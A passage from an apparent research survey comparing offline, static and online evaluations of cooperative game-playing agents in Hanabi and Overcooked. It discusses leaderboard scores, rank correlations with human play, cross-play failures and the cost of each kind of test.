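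Much of the disagreement comes from the clone, which accounts for 36 of the 68. Without it, $\rho$ rises to 0.26 with two players and 0.50 with three. The clone learned from 1,858 two-player games, and the worst of them scored 13, so it never saw a game go badly wrong. The offline test doesn't reveal this weakness, but at least half of the clone's live games score zero. Practice with copies of itself raised the clone's mean score by more than 10 points and its loss by only 0.10.

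The best response to a clone has the opposite problem. Its loss is 10.82, much higher than the roughly 3.00 it would get by guessing evenly among the 20 possible moves. It was trained to score points, and nothing in that training rewards it for leaving some probability on moves it doesn't intend to make. When a person makes one of those moves, its loss is very large.

The agent's designer can also remove that penalty easily by mixing the agent's probabilities with an even guess, in proportions of 90 to 10. Every move would then have a probability of at least 0.005, so the loss would at least halve, to no more than 5.30. The agent's most likely move would stay the same in every position, so if it always plays that move, its games wouldn't change.

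The reference rows show the same thing among strong players. With two players, the proxies and the best response to a clone of all the data score within 0.2 points of each other, but the proxies have a loss of 0.54 and the best response has a loss of 5.00. OBL is the only entrant that does well on both score and loss, and it used no human data. Its training discourages private conventions, which probably keeps its moves closer to what people would do.

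Dizdarević and colleagues did rely on the loss once, to choose among three trained versions of each method that learns from human data. They entered the version with the lowest loss on validation games. The versions hardly differed, so this probably had little effect on the results, but the leaderboard gives reason to choose by playing games instead.

Even in the static column, the ranking depends on whether agents are compared by mean or median score. FCP and Other-Play have level means, but Other-Play's median is three points higher because its games tend to go either very well or very badly. Which agent is better depends on how much a tester wants to avoid very bad games.

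### What has changed since 2025

The organisers' web page for the challenge, AH2AC2, repeats the 2025 figures and lists no later entrants, so the DeepSeek-R1 rows are the results of a 2025 model. The researchers asked it for one move at a time, without any training on Hanabi, and could run only 100 games. With so many scores of zero, the standard error of a mean over 100 games is about a point, so DeepSeek-R1's 0.6-point lead in three-player games over the clone that practised means little.

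More recent models do much better by writing programs instead. In the November 2026 study by Chirra and colleagues, the Hanabi programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without being given a description of the conventions averaged 19.34 with the challenge's proxies. Neural networks trained with the help of GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 21.75, compared with 19.70 for OBL.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones. OBL scored 21.04 on the leaderboard, and the proxies average 23.80 with copies of themselves in the 2026 study, compared with 22.55 and 22.97 in the original, so the set-ups must differ in some way. Agents within the 2026 study can still be compared fairly, because they all played with the same partners.

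### Two fixed partners, two rankings

Chirra and colleagues also tested their agents with the hand-written Will-Hanabi bot. The bot and the proxies agree only moderately. Over the study's 14 agents, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.67, and some agents move a long way:

| Agent | With other runs of the same method | With the challenge's proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
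| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| OBL | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1's program, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1's program, conventions given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

OBL ranks third of the 14 with the proxies and twelfth with the bot. Telling Fable 5.1 the conventions also affected its two scores differently, raising the one with the bot by more than five points and lowering the one with the proxies by about one, though that drop is within the noise. The bot follows its rulebook strictly, while the proxies learned from people who combine the conventions in their own ways, so it makes sense that knowing the rulebook matters more with the bot. Nobody has established whether the bot or the proxies play more like an ordinary player on the site.

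The first column shows cross-play between separate runs of one method, the most common test in this field. Self-play with extra randomness scores highest of the 14 agents on this test and lowest with the proxies. Its separate runs evidently settled on compatible conventions, but not the ones people use. Chirra and colleagues call a high score on this test necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers.

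Cross-play can reveal failures that don't show up when an agent plays with copies of itself. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which four agents on a small grid must each reach a different one of four goals, which they can share out in 24 ways. Agents trained with six different methods scored between 943 and 990 with copies of themselves, but between 77 and 957 in cross-play with separately trained agents. The two methods that tied for the highest score with copies scored only 77 and 131 in cross-play. The paper's own method scored 957. It trains agents with partners that have learned to avoid particular states and so divide the goals in different ways.

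### Fixed partners and people

The ZSC-Eval study is the most direct check of static tests against human players. Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their scores with people on two Overcooked layouts, then ranked them again by their scores with three kinds of fixed partner. The table shows the rank correlations with the human results. The "without self-play" columns show the correlations after removing self-play, the weakest method.

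| Fixed partners | Coordination Ring, all five methods | Without self-play | Counter Circuit, all five methods | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.8 |

These figures are very coarse because they compare only five methods. The highest value below 1 is 0.90, which occurs when two methods with adjacent ranks swap places. Five of the 120 possible orders give 0.90 or higher, so chance alone would produce such a value about 4 per cent of the time. It would produce 0.60 or higher 17.5 per cent of the time.

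The figures are also somewhat inflated because plain self-play came last in all eight rankings, and any sensible test should rank it low. Among the four methods that are hard to separate, rankings with human proxies on Counter Circuit are almost no guide to the human order, and rankings with self-play partners nearly reverse it. Rankings with ZSC-Eval's partners still agree well with the human order in both kitchens.

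Tests with self-play partners favour COLE, possibly because it has trained with similar partners. COLE keeps retraining its agent with the partners it cooperates with worst. In the *JaxAHT* benchmark, COLE was often the weakest method, but it did best with independently trained self-play agents. The researchers suspect that COLE's training partners closely resemble such agents.

People ranked MEP, which rewards its training partners for varied play, first on Coordination Ring and third on Counter Circuit, while HSP went from third to first. The correlation between the two human rankings is 0.60, the same as between people and proxies on Counter Circuit, so changing the kitchen reordered the methods as much as replacing people with proxies did there. The published ranks have no margins of error, so some of both changes may be noise.

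In a larger comparison published in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues scored their Overcooked agent and its rivals in cross-play, with cloned human proxies, and with 73 people. Their agent came first in all three tests. This is encouraging, but the agreement concerns only the top place, and the people played in two kitchens while the other two tests covered five.

Their study also shows how much test results can depend on the kitchens used. Most of the rival methods trained separately on each of the five standard layouts. On 100 new layouts, those methods failed almost completely, while the two methods trained on many generated kitchens still worked. A static test on the five standard layouts would have shown a gap between the methods but would have missed this near-total failure.

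### One set of agents, all three tests

Of the researchers discussed here, only Shih and colleagues put the same agents through offline, static and online tests. They report the same trend in all three, and their low-rank agent did well in each.

Shih and colleagues used the offline and static results to form their study's stated hypothesis that the low-rank agent would do best with people, and it did. If the five agents had really been equal, this prediction would have had a one in five chance of being correct, so the result is some evidence, though modest, that offline and static tests can predict which agent does best with people.

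The other reasons are weaker. The static test hardly separated the top three agents, so the human results had little to confirm. The static figures are averages over five kitchens, while the human figures come only from Counter Circuit, and ZSC-Eval found that the ranking with human partners can change from one kitchen to another. All the rankings also depend on the same small collection of recorded games, which supplied the training data, the offline test and the cloned partners. An agent that suits those players' habits therefore has an advantage in two of the three tests.

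The agents were also unusually alike. All five learned by imitating recorded play, without practising for points, so nothing in their training would have made them as overconfident as the best response on the Hanabi leaderboard. It is reasonable to expect the loss to be more useful for choosing between such similar agents. The three leaderboard methods that used human data had been trained for different purposes, and in two-player games their order by loss is the reverse of their order by score.

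### Costs and blind spots

Offline tests take the fewest resources to run once the records exist, while static tests vary a good deal. Wang and colleagues rate self-play partners and their own partners as needing few resources, human proxies as needing a moderate amount, and hand-written partners as needing many. The agent under test can also take a lot of resources. Dizdarević and colleagues had to cut DeepSeek-R1's games from 1,000 to 100 because the model generated a long answer for every move, and they trained FCP only once because its population contained 144 saved agents.

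Human studies can cost less in wages than people expect. Zhang and colleagues paid $19.46 an hour on average, and at that rate half an hour from each of 73 people would cost about $710.

In the table, an online test appears twice because simulated partners and people differ on nearly every point.

| Test | What it needs | Can a tester repeat it exactly? | Can the ego agent influence the partner? | Errors it misses |
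|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Records of joint play | Yes | No | Mistakes that lead to unrecorded positions; the partner's answers to the agent's own moves; how much each mistake costs |
| Static | A simulator and fixed partners, plus records if the partners are clones | Yes, with the same partners and random seeds | Within a game, but not the partner's rule | Failures with kinds of partner missing from the set; slowness to notice that a partner has changed |
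| Online, simulated partners | A simulator and partners that switch or learn | Yes, if each partner restarts from the same saved state | Within a game, and between games if the partner learns | Failures with kinds of change that the designer left out |
| Online, people | A playable game and willing players | No | Yes, within and between games | Rare failures, because people play few games; a lack of adaptation that the person's own practice hides |
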